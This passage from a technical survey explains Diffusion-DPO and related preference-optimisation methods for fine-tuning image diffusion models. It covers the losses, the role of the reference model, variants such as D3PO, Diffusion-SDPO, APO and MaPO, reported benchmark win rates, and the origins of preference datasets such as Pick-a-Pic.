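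All three centres depend on noise. The correct centre follows from the noise $\epsilon$ that the training program added, and the two models' centres follow from the noise they predict. Each squared distance is thus a fixed multiple of a denoising error. Write $e^w_\theta$ and $e^l_\theta$ for the trained model's errors on the noisy winner and loser, and $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ and $e^l_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

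$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta T w_t \big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $w_t$ is a positive weight for the noise level. Training averages this over pairs, noise levels and draws of noise. The loss falls when the trained model gets better than the reference model at denoising the winner, and it also falls when the trained model gets worse at denoising the loser.

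Lai and colleagues finish with a simpler version that drops the log-sigmoid and minimises the weighted bracket directly. The bracket has no lowest value, because the error on the loser can grow without limit. Every pair would also keep the same influence on training however well the model had learned it. With the log-sigmoid, a pair's influence fades as the model learns it, as it does when Bradley–Terry scores are fitted.

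### One training step

Both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues print their own methods as pseudocode, and removing their additions leaves the following steps for one pair:

1. Draw a prompt with its winner and loser from the dataset.
2. Draw one noise level $t$ and one set of noise $\epsilon$, and mix both pictures with that same noise.
3. Run the trained model and the frozen reference model on both noisy pictures, along with the prompt, to get four noise predictions.
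4. Compute the squared difference between each prediction and $\epsilon$.
5. Combine the four errors in the formula above.
6. Compute the gradient through the trained model's two predictions and update its weights. The reference model does not change.

Using the same noise for both pictures makes the comparison less erratic, since a lucky or unlucky draw then affects both. No step generates a picture or calls a reward model.

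In practice, training averages the gradient over many pairs before each update. Li and colleagues trained their own variant on four processors, each handling two pairs at a time, 256 times per update, for a total of 2,048 pairs. Wang and colleagues say standard Diffusion-DPO takes around 2,000 updates of that size, which is nearly five passes through Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of users' choices with 851,293 usable pairs. Wang and colleagues measured a training time of 205.6 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

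Published values of beta are much larger than the 1 and 0.1 in the four-image example. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, follow Wallace and colleagues and use 3,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL. Much of the difference arises because programs usually include $T$, often 1,000, and $w_t$ in beta. Even so, with a larger beta, a smaller change in the model is enough to lower the loss by a given amount. If the whole factor $\beta T w_t$ is 20, the bracket has to reach −0.05 before the loss falls to 0.313, whereas −0.005 is enough if the factor is 200.

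### Equal losses for better and worse models

Suppose the factor is 20 and the reference model has an error of 1.00 on both noisy pictures.

| Trained model | Winner error | Loser error | Bracket | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better on the winner, worse on the loser | 0.98 | 1.03 | −0.05 | 0.313 |
| Better on both | 0.93 | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.313 |
| Worse on both | 1.02 | 1.07 | −0.05 | 0.313 |

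The trained model begins as a copy of the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, which corresponds to a 50% chance that people pick the winner. In the second row, the bracket is $-0.02 - 0.03 = -0.05$. Multiplying by −20 gives 1, and $-\log \text{sigmoid}(1)$ is 0.313, which corresponds to a 73% chance.

In the last row the bracket is $0.02 - 0.07$, which is again −0.05. The loss is just as low, although the model has become worse at denoising the picture that people chose. Denoising errors stand in for log-probabilities here, so the model may well have become less likely to generate either picture. If so, the lost probability has gone to other pictures, about which this pair holds no information. This is a realistic possibility because pre-training has already pushed the error on ordinary pictures close to the lowest level the network can reach, while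 nothing stops errors from rising. Several later methods add safeguards to keep the model from getting worse at denoising the chosen picture.

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows probability moving to the wrong places. They trained a tiny diffusion model on points that lie on a circle inside a 32-dimensional space, then fine-tuned it on pairs in which the winner came from the right half of the circle and the loser from the left. The DPO-tuned model shifted towards the right half, but it also produced many points that were not on the circle. The equivalent for an image model would be a picture that is less like the disliked ones but doesn't resemble any real picture.

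### D3PO: learning from the model's own path

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) reached a similar loss by treating denoising as a series of decisions. Their paper, *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, calls the method D3PO. They started from the problem that applying DPO to a complete path takes too much memory. It requires storing gradients for 20 to 50 intermediate images, at about 6 gigabytes each even with LoRA, for a total of more than 100 gigabytes.

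In D3PO, the situation at each step consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the decision is which slightly cleaner image comes next. Every decision has a value $Q$, the total reward it should eventually lead to. The best way to decide, with a KL penalty at each step, has the same exponential form as $p^*$, with $Q$ in place of the reward. Inverting it gives a loss for a single step:

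$$L_t = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t)}\right)$$

D3PO looks almost the same as the one-step version of Diffusion-DPO, and Liu and colleagues say the main difference is where the noisy images come from. In D3PO the model generates both pictures from the same starting noise in 20 steps, and the program saves every intermediate image. A person picks the better finished picture, and training then applies the loss at all 20 steps. D3PO can compute the log-ratio at the exact $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler drew, so it doesn't need the forward-noising approximation. However, it can learn only from pictures whose intermediate images were saved, while Diffusion-DPO can use any two pictures for the same prompt, including those in large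 public datasets.

People see only the finished pictures, so in D3PO Yang and colleagues assume that every step on the winner's path was better than the matching step on the loser's. Some game-playing programs similarly give credit to every move in a game they won. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which introduces a method for training on likes and dislikes of single images, describes the objective that results from D3PO's assumption as approximate.

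The derivation also has a gap, because Yang and colleagues leave the normalising constant out of the optimum for each step. This does no harm at the first step, where both paths start from the same noisy image and the constants would cancel. After that the paths have separated, and the constants will generally differ. DPO's simplicity depends on the constants cancelling, so for most of the 20 steps D3PO is better seen as a plausible rule than as a consequence of the theory.

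D3PO worked well in practice, though, on faults for which no good reward model existed, such as malformed hands. People sorted 1,000 images for the prompt "1 hand" in each of five rounds, and the share of normal hands rose markedly. After each round, the newly tuned model became the reference model for the next. In another experiment, 16 people compared pairs of images for how well they matched the prompt, with 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Five other people then judged the results on 300 prompts. They preferred D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for a method that weights training images by a reward, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for fine-tuning on the preferred images alone.

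### Which divergence the loss reduces

The previous section showed that the best trade-off between reward and change is the $q$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$. This is called the reverse KL, and it is an average over the trained model's own images. Li and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO in effect minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$, which is an average over images from the target. Both are zero when $q$ equals $p^*$, but they differ when the model can't match the target exactly, as is usual.

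Suppose the target distribution is 60% cats, 40% dogs and no blends of the two. A model that draws only cats has a reverse KL of 0.51 but an infinite forward KL, because it never draws a dog. A model that splits its output evenly between cats, dogs and blends has a forward KL of 0.43 but an infinite reverse KL, because the target contains no blends. Minimising the forward KL therefore favours a model that covers everything in the target, even if it also draws some blends. Li and colleagues call this "mean-seeking" and blame it for blurry or diluted pictures.

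Their theorem extends the loss from two pictures per prompt to many, all drawn from the reference model, where each picture gets a share of the preference based on its reward. As the number of pictures grows without limit, the gradient of the path-level loss becomes the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}^* \,\|\, \hat{p}_\theta)$. Here $\hat{p}^*$ is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$, and $\hat{p}_\theta$ is proportional to $p_\theta^{\beta}\, p_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}$, a mixture of the trained and reference models. This result describes the loss with ideal data, whereas a real run has two pictures per comparison, often from other models, and a single recorded choice between them.

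Li and colleagues illustrate the claim with points on a plane. The preferred points form two clusters in a 6:4 ratio, and the unwanted points form a third. The Diffusion-DPO model moved away from the unwanted cluster but spread its points rather evenly. The model trained with their own method, DMPO, which minimises the reverse KL, concentrated its points on the larger preferred cluster. They consider this result more accurate, but it is also a fault that the model largely ignores the smaller cluster, which holds 40% of the preferred points.

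Other experiments found the opposite failure, in which the model covers too little of the target. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on eight clusters of points, half of them preferred, and found that with too much training the Diffusion-DPO model overfitted and collapsed on to part of the target. Wang and colleagues measured how much a tuned model's pictures for the same prompt differ from each other, and report that ordinary DPO progressively reduces this variety. A method that simply minimised the forward KL should cover too much. A likely explanation is that each recorded pair has one fixed winner, so widening the gap between the two errors always lowers the loss a little further, whatever happens to the rest of the distribution.

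The gains from reversing the divergence are also uneven. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the reward model PickScore scored DMPO's picture higher than Diffusion-DPO's for 73.4% of prompts. On SDXL the figure was 51.5%, close to a tie.

### How the tuned models scored

Wallace and colleagues released the weights of their two tuned models, one based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one on SDXL, and later papers report their own tests of them. These tests usually measure a win rate. The tuned model and the original each generate an image for the same prompt, a reward model scores both, and the win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the tuned model's image scores higher. The table gives Diffusion-DPO's win rates on prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

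| Judge | SD 1.5 (Li and colleagues) | SD 1.5 (Jiang and colleagues) | SDXL (Li and colleagues) | SDXL (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 73.2 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 71.7 |
| HPS v2 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| ImageReward | 64.2 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| CLIP score | 61.2 | 55.9 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Aesthetic score | 69.4 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 53.3 |

PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward are networks trained on human choices. The aesthetic score rates a picture without regard to its prompt. The two research groups' results agree to within about five points, and both groups were promoting rival methods, so neither had a reason to favour Diffusion-DPO. The improvement is real by these measures, but moderate. On most of them, the original model still wins a quarter to a third of the time, and on SDXL the aesthetic score hardly changes. The PickScore result is weaker evidence because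 PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset Wallace and colleagues also used for training.

Diffusion-DPO compares less favourably with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the winners with the ordinary denoising error and ignores the losers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as Diffusion-DPO on all five measures, with 82.6% on HPS v2 and 77.8% on ImageReward. On SDXL it did much worse, with only 54.2% on PickScore. The origin of the training pictures probably explains this. Many came from an early version of SDXL and from an improved descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the older model could improve just by copying winners that were better than its own pictures. SDXL had little to gain from copying pictures of about its own standard, so the contrast between winner and loser helped it more.

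Diffusion-DPO also helps a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When Li and colleagues applied it, the model's average ImageReward score on the Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 0.98 to 1.22.

Diffusion-DPO had become a widely used baseline by 2026, when Wang and colleagues compared it with their own method, APO. APO keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but changes how it measures the denoising error, giving extra weight to directions in which a small change to the noisy image would greatly alter the reference model's prediction. Setting that extra weight to zero gives Diffusion-DPO again. They trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested on three sets of prompts, scoring the images with PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP score and the aesthetic score. Averaged over the four metrics, APO beat Diffusion-DPO for 63% to 64% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for 56% to 60% on SDXL. It needed 900 updates, compared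 with about 2,000 for Diffusion-DPO, and roughly half the computing time.

Wang and colleagues also had 40 participants each compare 50 sets of pictures from plain SDXL, the Diffusion-DPO version and the APO version, in shuffled order. Participants preferred APO in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality. The circle experiment suggests that realism should show the largest difference, since it suffers most when a model drifts away from anything that looks like a photograph.

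The training measurements fit that account. On captioned photographs from COCO, the FID of the Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose during training, more than that of any other method tested, while APO's fell from about 20 to 16.65. FID is a poor guide to which pictures people prefer, as SDXL's own results showed, but a steady rise does mean that the pictures are becoming less like the photographs. The reward scores rose over the same updates.

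## The reference model and what happens without it

At every training step, Diffusion-DPO's loss compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. One of the main reasons for keeping this copy is to limit drift, but the model's FID still rose during training. Researchers have responded by adding safeguards, by updating the reference model during training, and by removing it.

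### What the frozen copy contributes

DPO's derivation needs a reference model because the KL penalty measures distance from it. Without that penalty, the derivation would have no formula for $p^*$ to invert. Both the implicit reward and the cancellation of its constant between winner and loser follow from that formula.

In the finished loss, the reference model supplies just two numbers per pair: its denoising errors on the noisy winner and the noisy loser. Neither depends on the weights under training. Write $k$ for the factor $\beta T w_t$ and $B$ for the bracket of four errors. The gradient of the loss is then

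$$\nabla L = k\, \text{sigmoid}(kB)\, \big(\nabla e^w_\theta - \nabla e^l_\theta\big)$$

The reference model's errors appear only inside $B$, so the choice of reference affects the size of the update for a given pair but not its direction. The sigmoid factor starts at 0.5, when $B$ is zero, and falls to 0.27 when $kB$ reaches −1 and to less than 0.01 at −5. The reference model therefore slows learning from a pair as the model's margin on it grows.

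Subtracting the reference errors also corrects for how hard each picture is to denoise. A photograph of a crowd usually has a larger error than one of a clear sky, regardless of which people prefer. The reference model's error is also larger for the crowd, by a similar amount, so the subtraction removes most of that difference.

### Memory and extra passes

Training on each pair of images takes four forward passes, two of them through the reference model. Those two take less computation because they need no gradients, but the training program can't save their outputs for reuse because it draws fresh noise each time. The reference model's copy of SDXL's 2.6 billion denoising weights also takes up about 5.2 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight.

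*Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared Diffusion-DPO with the paper's own reference-free method, MaPO, on SDXL. In one pass through Pick-a-Pic v2 on four A100 GPUs, MaPO took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less peak memory. It also fitted 16 pairs on each GPU at once, compared with 4 for Diffusion-DPO. The savings were smaller on Stable Diffusion 1.5. There, *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 162 seconds per update and 53.8 gigabytes of memory for MaPO, compared with 183 seconds and 57.0 gigabytes for Diffusion-DPO.

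LoRA removes the need for a second copy of the model, because the program can switch the adapter off, run the reference passes and switch it on again. The passes still take time. Wang and colleagues trained SDXL this way with a rank-32 adapter, and memory use peaked at 16.5 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose denoising network is about a third the size of SDXL's, took 15.4 gigabytes.

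### A growing margin with a worsening winner

Restraining the margin does not stop the model from getting worse at denoising both pictures. As the previous section's worked example showed, the loss can still fall when this happens, provided the loser's error rises faster. When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the margin widened as intended, but the errors on winners and losers both tended to rise. With longer training, PickScore and HPS v2 first improved and then levelled off or declined, and the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture faults.

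The Diffusion-DPO loss also leaves most of the model's behaviour unchecked. In the original objective, the KL penalty is averaged over the trained model's own pictures. The Diffusion-DPO loss evaluates the reference model only on pictures in the dataset, so if the trained model starts to produce a new kind of picture, no term compares the two models on those pictures.

### When one side always wins

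Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified another weakness of the KL penalty in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every rater prefers image A to image B, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap in reward, because no finite gap gives A a 100% chance of winning. The formula for $p^*$ then gives B zero probability relative to A, whatever the value of beta, since no finite penalty coefficient can balance an infinite reward.

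Small samples often make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If 80% of people would choose A, the correct reward gap is only 1.39, but three raters will all choose A about half the time. With one recorded choice per pair, every preference in the dataset looks unanimous. Fitting the DPO loss perfectly to such data would mean treating every losing picture as forbidden, including harmless ones that many people would have chosen.

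Real training doesn't get that far, because a network can't fit each pair separately, similar pairs with opposite outcomes limit the gap, and developers stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has a further protection, because in practice a separate reward model underfits the data and so assigns finite gaps. DPO loses that protection by removing the reward model.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself, which can't exceed 1, in place of an unbounded reward. Let $h$ be the winner's log-ratio between trained and reference model minus the loser's. For one recorded choice, the IPO loss is, up to a constant,

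$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss always falls a little as $h$ grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a target value of $h$. With beta at 0.1 the target is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the winner over the loser by about 148 and then stop. If $h$ goes above 5, the IPO loss rises, and training pushes $h$ back down.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise credits the squared loss with keeping these ratios near the reference model's. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO still controls only the ratio between the two outputs, so both probabilities can fall together while $h$ stays at its target value. All three papers concern language models or small abstract problems, but the objection also applies to images, because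 a model that gets worse on both pictures can satisfy a squared loss as easily as a logistic one.

A different approach is to make the penalty steeper. In *Diffusion Preference Alignment via Attenuated Kullback–Leibler Regularization*, Zhang and Xiang (2025) add a higher-order divergence to the KL term. If $z$ is the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, the implicit reward becomes $\beta(\eta \log z + \gamma z^n)$. Once $z$ is large, $z^n$ grows much faster than $\log z$, so a smaller departure from the reference model produces the same gap in reward.

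They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 and asked five people to judge each of 200 pairs of pictures. The majority preferred the new method's picture to Diffusion-DPO's in 73.4% of pairs. However, the loss they print for diffusion models replaces $z^n$ with separate exponentials of the two models' errors, which is a different expression, so the result supports that loss more than the divergence it is based on.

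### Scaling down the loser's gradient

Fu and colleagues address the worsening winner directly. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors with respect to the weights. An update with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g_w - \lambda g_l)$, where $\lambda$ is the loser's weight and equals 1 in Diffusion-DPO. To first order, meaning for a small enough step, the winner's error changes by

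$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

If the inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, the winner's error can't rise. If it is positive, raising the loser's error tends to raise the winner's too, and the update is safe only when

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1 and its inner product with $g_l$ is 1.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the winner's error rises by $0.6\eta$. The largest safe value of $\lambda$ is 0.625, which leaves the winner's error unchanged.

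This bound is slow to compute exactly because each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Diffusion-SDPO instead uses the gradients with respect to the network's output, which are the differences between predicted and added noise. It multiplies the resulting bound by $1 - \mu$, where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1, and caps $\lambda$ at 1. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the exact version took 314 seconds per update, compared with 184 for the approximate version and 183 for plain Diffusion-DPO. The exact and approximate versions had almost identical PickScores, 0.2176 and 0.2174.

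The shortcut weakens the guarantee, because the output gradients can point in different directions from the weight gradients. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the first-order argument is less reliable where the loss curves sharply. The argument also covers only one pair at a time, while each update averages 2,048 pairs, so an update that is safe for one winner may still harm another.

Fu and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 2,000 updates and tested on the prompts released with the HPS v2 reward model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised Diffusion-DPO's average ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62, and the new pictures won an average of 67.9% of comparisons across five measures. The winner's error now fell, and the loser's fell more slowly. On SDXL, the ImageReward score rose only from 1.016 to 1.033. They also tested Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates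 and edits images, with about 33,000 pairs. Its HPS v2 score was 0.2986 before training, 0.2997 after ordinary DPO and 0.3082 with the safeguard.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone reached an ImageReward score of 0.66, slightly above the safeguarded method. The chosen $\mu$ of 0.9 cuts the loser's weight to 0.1 when the two output gradients are equal, so much of the safeguarded method's benefit on this model may come from largely ignoring the loser. On SDXL, however, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.905 to 0.853, and the safeguarded method did much better.

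### Letting the reference model move

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite concern, that a frozen reference model keeps the trained model too close to its starting point. They therefore replace the reference model with a copy of the trained model at regular intervals, such as every 32 updates. Just after each replacement the two models are identical, so $B$ is zero and every pair again contributes to the update at half strength.

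Without a limit, the denoising errors grew, the reference model moved ever further from the pre-trained one, and the pictures deteriorated. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because the reference model no longer provides useful regularisation once it has lost the ability to make plausible pictures.

They stop replacing the reference model once it differs too much from the pre-trained model. The program compares the two models' denoising errors on a few preferred images from each batch, and fixes the reference model when the difference passes a threshold of 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 0.002 for SDXL. They limit the reference model rather than the trained one because constraining the trained model directly would restrict the exploration they want.

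The difference in errors is a rough substitute for a KL divergence. It can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is, so the earlier version takes its absolute value. It can also be zero when two models make quite different predictions, if their errors are equal.

The table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested on its prompts.

| Training method | PickScore | ImageReward |
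|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, fixed reference | 21.36 | 0.32 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 19.75 | −0.39 |
| Beta cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 | 0.23 |
| Reference reset to the original at the threshold | 21.50 | 0.38 |
| Updated reference, fixed at the threshold | 21.88 | 0.58 |
| The same, with more weight on early denoising steps | 21.93 | 0.65 |

Weakening the constraint to the reference model, with a lower beta or larger updates, made the trained model worse. Moving the reference model a limited distance gave most of the improvement. The full method, which also changes the denoising steps, beat Diffusion-DPO in an average of 67% to 70% of comparisons across three prompt sets. On SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts, it won 60.9% of comparisons.

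### Bringing the reference model into generation

Jiang and colleagues proposed in February 2026 to keep the original model for generation as well as training. Their preference-guided diffusion borrows the formula for classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the sampler runs both the original and the tuned model and combines their noise predictions:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

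Setting $w = 0$ gives the original model, and $w = 1$ gives the tuned one. Values above 1 exaggerate what the tuned model has learned, so a small amount of fine-tuning can have a large effect. If the tuned model had reached $p^*$ exactly, the formula would correspond, for finished images, to multiplying the reward by $w$, or equivalently to dividing beta by $w$ after training. A real sampler only approximates this, because combining predictions at noisy steps doesn't exactly produce the distribution for the scaled reward.

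A contrastive version removes the preference loss too. It fine-tunes one model on winners and another on losers, both with the ordinary denoising error, and adds $w$ times the difference between their predictions to the original model's prediction. Making a denoising error larger does not lower the loss in either training run.

Jiang and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and averaged win rates over six measures and two prompt sets. Against plain SDXL, Diffusion-DPO won 65.2% of comparisons, the guided version 70.3% and the contrastive version 70.8%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the guided version won 63.7%, no better than Diffusion-DPO's 63.8%, but the contrastive version won 68.8%. The new methods could also combine higher rewards with lower FID and more variety.

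With guidance, reward scores on SDXL rose until $w$ was about 6 and then fell, and the pictures became less natural at high values of $w$. Guidance also doubles the time needed to generate an image, although Jiang and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the contrastive version's combined prediction.

### Drift away from realistic pictures

Almost every possible combination of pixel values looks like static. Realistic pictures occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, which mathematicians model as a curved surface called a manifold. Moving along the surface turns one realistic picture into another, for example by altering a pose, while moving off it produces something that no longer looks like a picture of anything. Wang and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO drifts off this surface because the denoising error weights every direction equally.

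Their method, APO, gives extra weight to the directions in which the reference model's prediction is most sensitive, because those probably lead off the surface. The matrix $J$ of these sensitivities gives a new measure of a prediction's error $\delta$:

$$R(\delta) = \|\delta\|^2 + \lambda \|J^\top \delta\|^2$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. At 0.8, the value used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an error in a direction with sensitivity 3 counts 8.2 times as much as under the ordinary measure, while one with sensitivity 0.1 counts almost the same. APO avoids computing $J$ in full by adding a small random change to each noisy picture, running the reference model once more and measuring how the prediction changes. This adds about 5% to peak memory.

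On winners, the new measure discourages errors in sensitive directions, as intended. On losers the sign is reversed, so a larger error in a sensitive direction lowers the loss by more than before. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that drift must decrease, and the evidence that it does is experimental. In the toy problem, APO's points stayed close to the circle, unlike DPO's, and APO's FID on COCO fell during training. FID generally rose for the other preference methods in that test, including Diffusion-SDPO, which suggests that protecting the winner's error isn't enough to keep pictures realistic. Wang and colleagues warn that APO may work less well when the preference data are noisy or differ greatly from what the reference model learned.

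### Reference mismatch and MaPO

The same situation leads Hong and colleagues to reject the reference model. They define reference mismatch as the divergence between the distribution of the preference data and that of the initial reference model. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in the first version of the MaPO paper, explain the problem with an inequality. Diffusion-DPO pushes the trained model towards

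$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_\theta(x_l)} > \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}$$

Suppose the winner is pixel art, the loser is a photograph, and the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to make the photograph. The inequality holds as soon as the trained model brings that ratio below 1,000. With beta at 1 and a reward gap of 1, the ideal model is still 368 times as likely to make the photograph as the pixel art. The KL objective is designed to produce this compromise, so the result is a fault only if the user wanted pixel art as the normal output.

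Lowering beta is the obvious response, but Hong and colleagues argue that it tends to damage picture quality, and the experiment by Kang and colleagues with a lower beta agrees. MaPO drops the reference model and scores each picture by the trained model's own denoising error $e$:

$$\phi(e) = \left(\frac{e}{\exp(e) - 1}\right)^{\beta}$$

The score is close to 1 for a very small error and approaches 0 as the error grows. The full loss for a pair is

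$$L_{\text{MaPO}} = e^w_\theta - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \text{sigmoid}\big(\phi(e^w_\theta) - \phi(e^l_\theta)\big)$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner, and the second rewards a margin over the loser. Beta here controls how sharply the score responds to small errors, not the distance from another model. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, their difference can't exceed 1, and the log-sigmoid part can't fall below 0.313. Once the loser's error is large, increasing it further therefore brings almost no gain.

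### Styles and personalisation

The 2024 version tested MaPO on pairs of images that SDXL had generated from 1,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts. The researchers made the winners by putting an instruction such as "Pixel art style image" before the prompt, and the losers by asking for a realistic image. SDXL could already produce the winning style when instructed, so training had to make that style the default. With GPT-4o, a commercial AI model, as judge, MaPO beat both Diffusion-DPO and supervised fine-tuning at least 73% of the time on these style sets and a similar safety set.

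For the 2026 version, Hong and colleagues made new pairs with a different image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell, and trained SDXL on datasets of increasing size. After training on 5,000 cartoon pairs, the MaPO model drew a landscape in cartoon style, while the Diffusion-DPO model did not properly pick up the style. MaPO's lead was smallest for cultural representation, larger for safety and largest for style, and the mismatch they had measured increased in the same order. This is the best evidence that mismatch matters, though the two AI models that graded the results had also filtered the training pairs.

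Personalisation, which teaches a model to draw one particular dog from a few photographs, had the largest mismatch. The photographs served as winners and the model's own pictures as losers. The table compares MaPO with two methods designed for this task, DreamBooth and direct consistency optimisation (DCO).

| Measure | DreamBooth | DCO | MaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the subject (DINOv2) | 84.69 | 89.12 | 89.51 |
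| Match to the prompt (SigLIP) | 61.60 | 70.45 | 73.60 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.91 | 5.92 | 5.97 |

DCO uses a reference model, yet it came within 0.4 points of MaPO on likeness. The test covered only two small datasets and did not include Diffusion-DPO. The test shows that personalisation can work without a reference model, but gives little support to the claim that using one impedes personalisation.

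### Whether MaPO has another anchor

MaPO keeps the model close to the winning pictures rather than to the old model, so how well it works depends on those pictures. On SDXL, fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic winners alone made the model worse in the tests by Fu and colleagues, while MaPO, which contains the same term, raised the ImageReward score from 0.905 to 0.970. MaPO's other term, the margin over the loser, evidently made up for mediocre winners. A short run with a low learning rate also keeps the model close to its starting weights.

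None of this protects pictures outside the dataset, but Diffusion-DPO's reference model doesn't directly protect them either. Park and colleagues' method for removing unsafe content adds a separate regulariser to protect them.

MaPO has no reference model, so it loses the correction for difficulty. If the winner is a busy crowd and the loser a clear sky, MaPO compares their raw errors and may train the model to close a gap that comes from the subject matter. Fu and colleagues make the related criticism that removing the reference model "weakens calibration of absolute error".

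On general preferences, where mismatch is small, the results are close and depend on the measure. After training SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2, Hong and colleagues reported an aesthetic score of 6.34 for MaPO and 6.03 for Diffusion-DPO, with equal PickScores. The first version of their paper also reported that MaPO ranked seventh and Diffusion-DPO twentieth on Imgsys, a public leaderboard of image models. Jiang and colleagues found a similar aesthetic advantage, but MaPO's average win rate over plain SDXL was only 60.8%, below Diffusion-DPO's 65.2%. By CLIP score on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, MaPO did no better than plain SDXL, winning 50.2% of comparisons, while Diffusion-DPO won 61.6%.

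A reference-free loss suits someone who wants SDXL to draw cartoons by default, because the training is meant to move the model away from its original behaviour. A developer who wants somewhat better versions of the pictures SDXL already makes has less reason to remove the reference model, though removing it saves time and memory. The better results for this second goal came from changing how the reference model is used.

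## The comparisons: datasets, their size and ways to need fewer

Diffusion-DPO needs a reference model and preference pairs, and researchers usually train on hundreds of thousands of pairs. Few can afford to collect that many, so most reuse a handful of public datasets, which contain old images and reflect particular tastes.

### Who compares the images

Pick-a-Pic, the training set for most of the results so far, came from a free web application (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). A visitor types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor keeps choosing until they change the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who clicked implausibly fast or generated sexual content.

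These users wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted to see, which other people can only guess. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices, the predictions scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing.

For HPD v2, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead hired 50 people to rank images and 7 to check the rankings. Most prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what people type into image generators. About 15% of the DiffusionDB prompts named the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contained "artstation", the name of a site where artists show their work. The team therefore first used ChatGPT to rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words.

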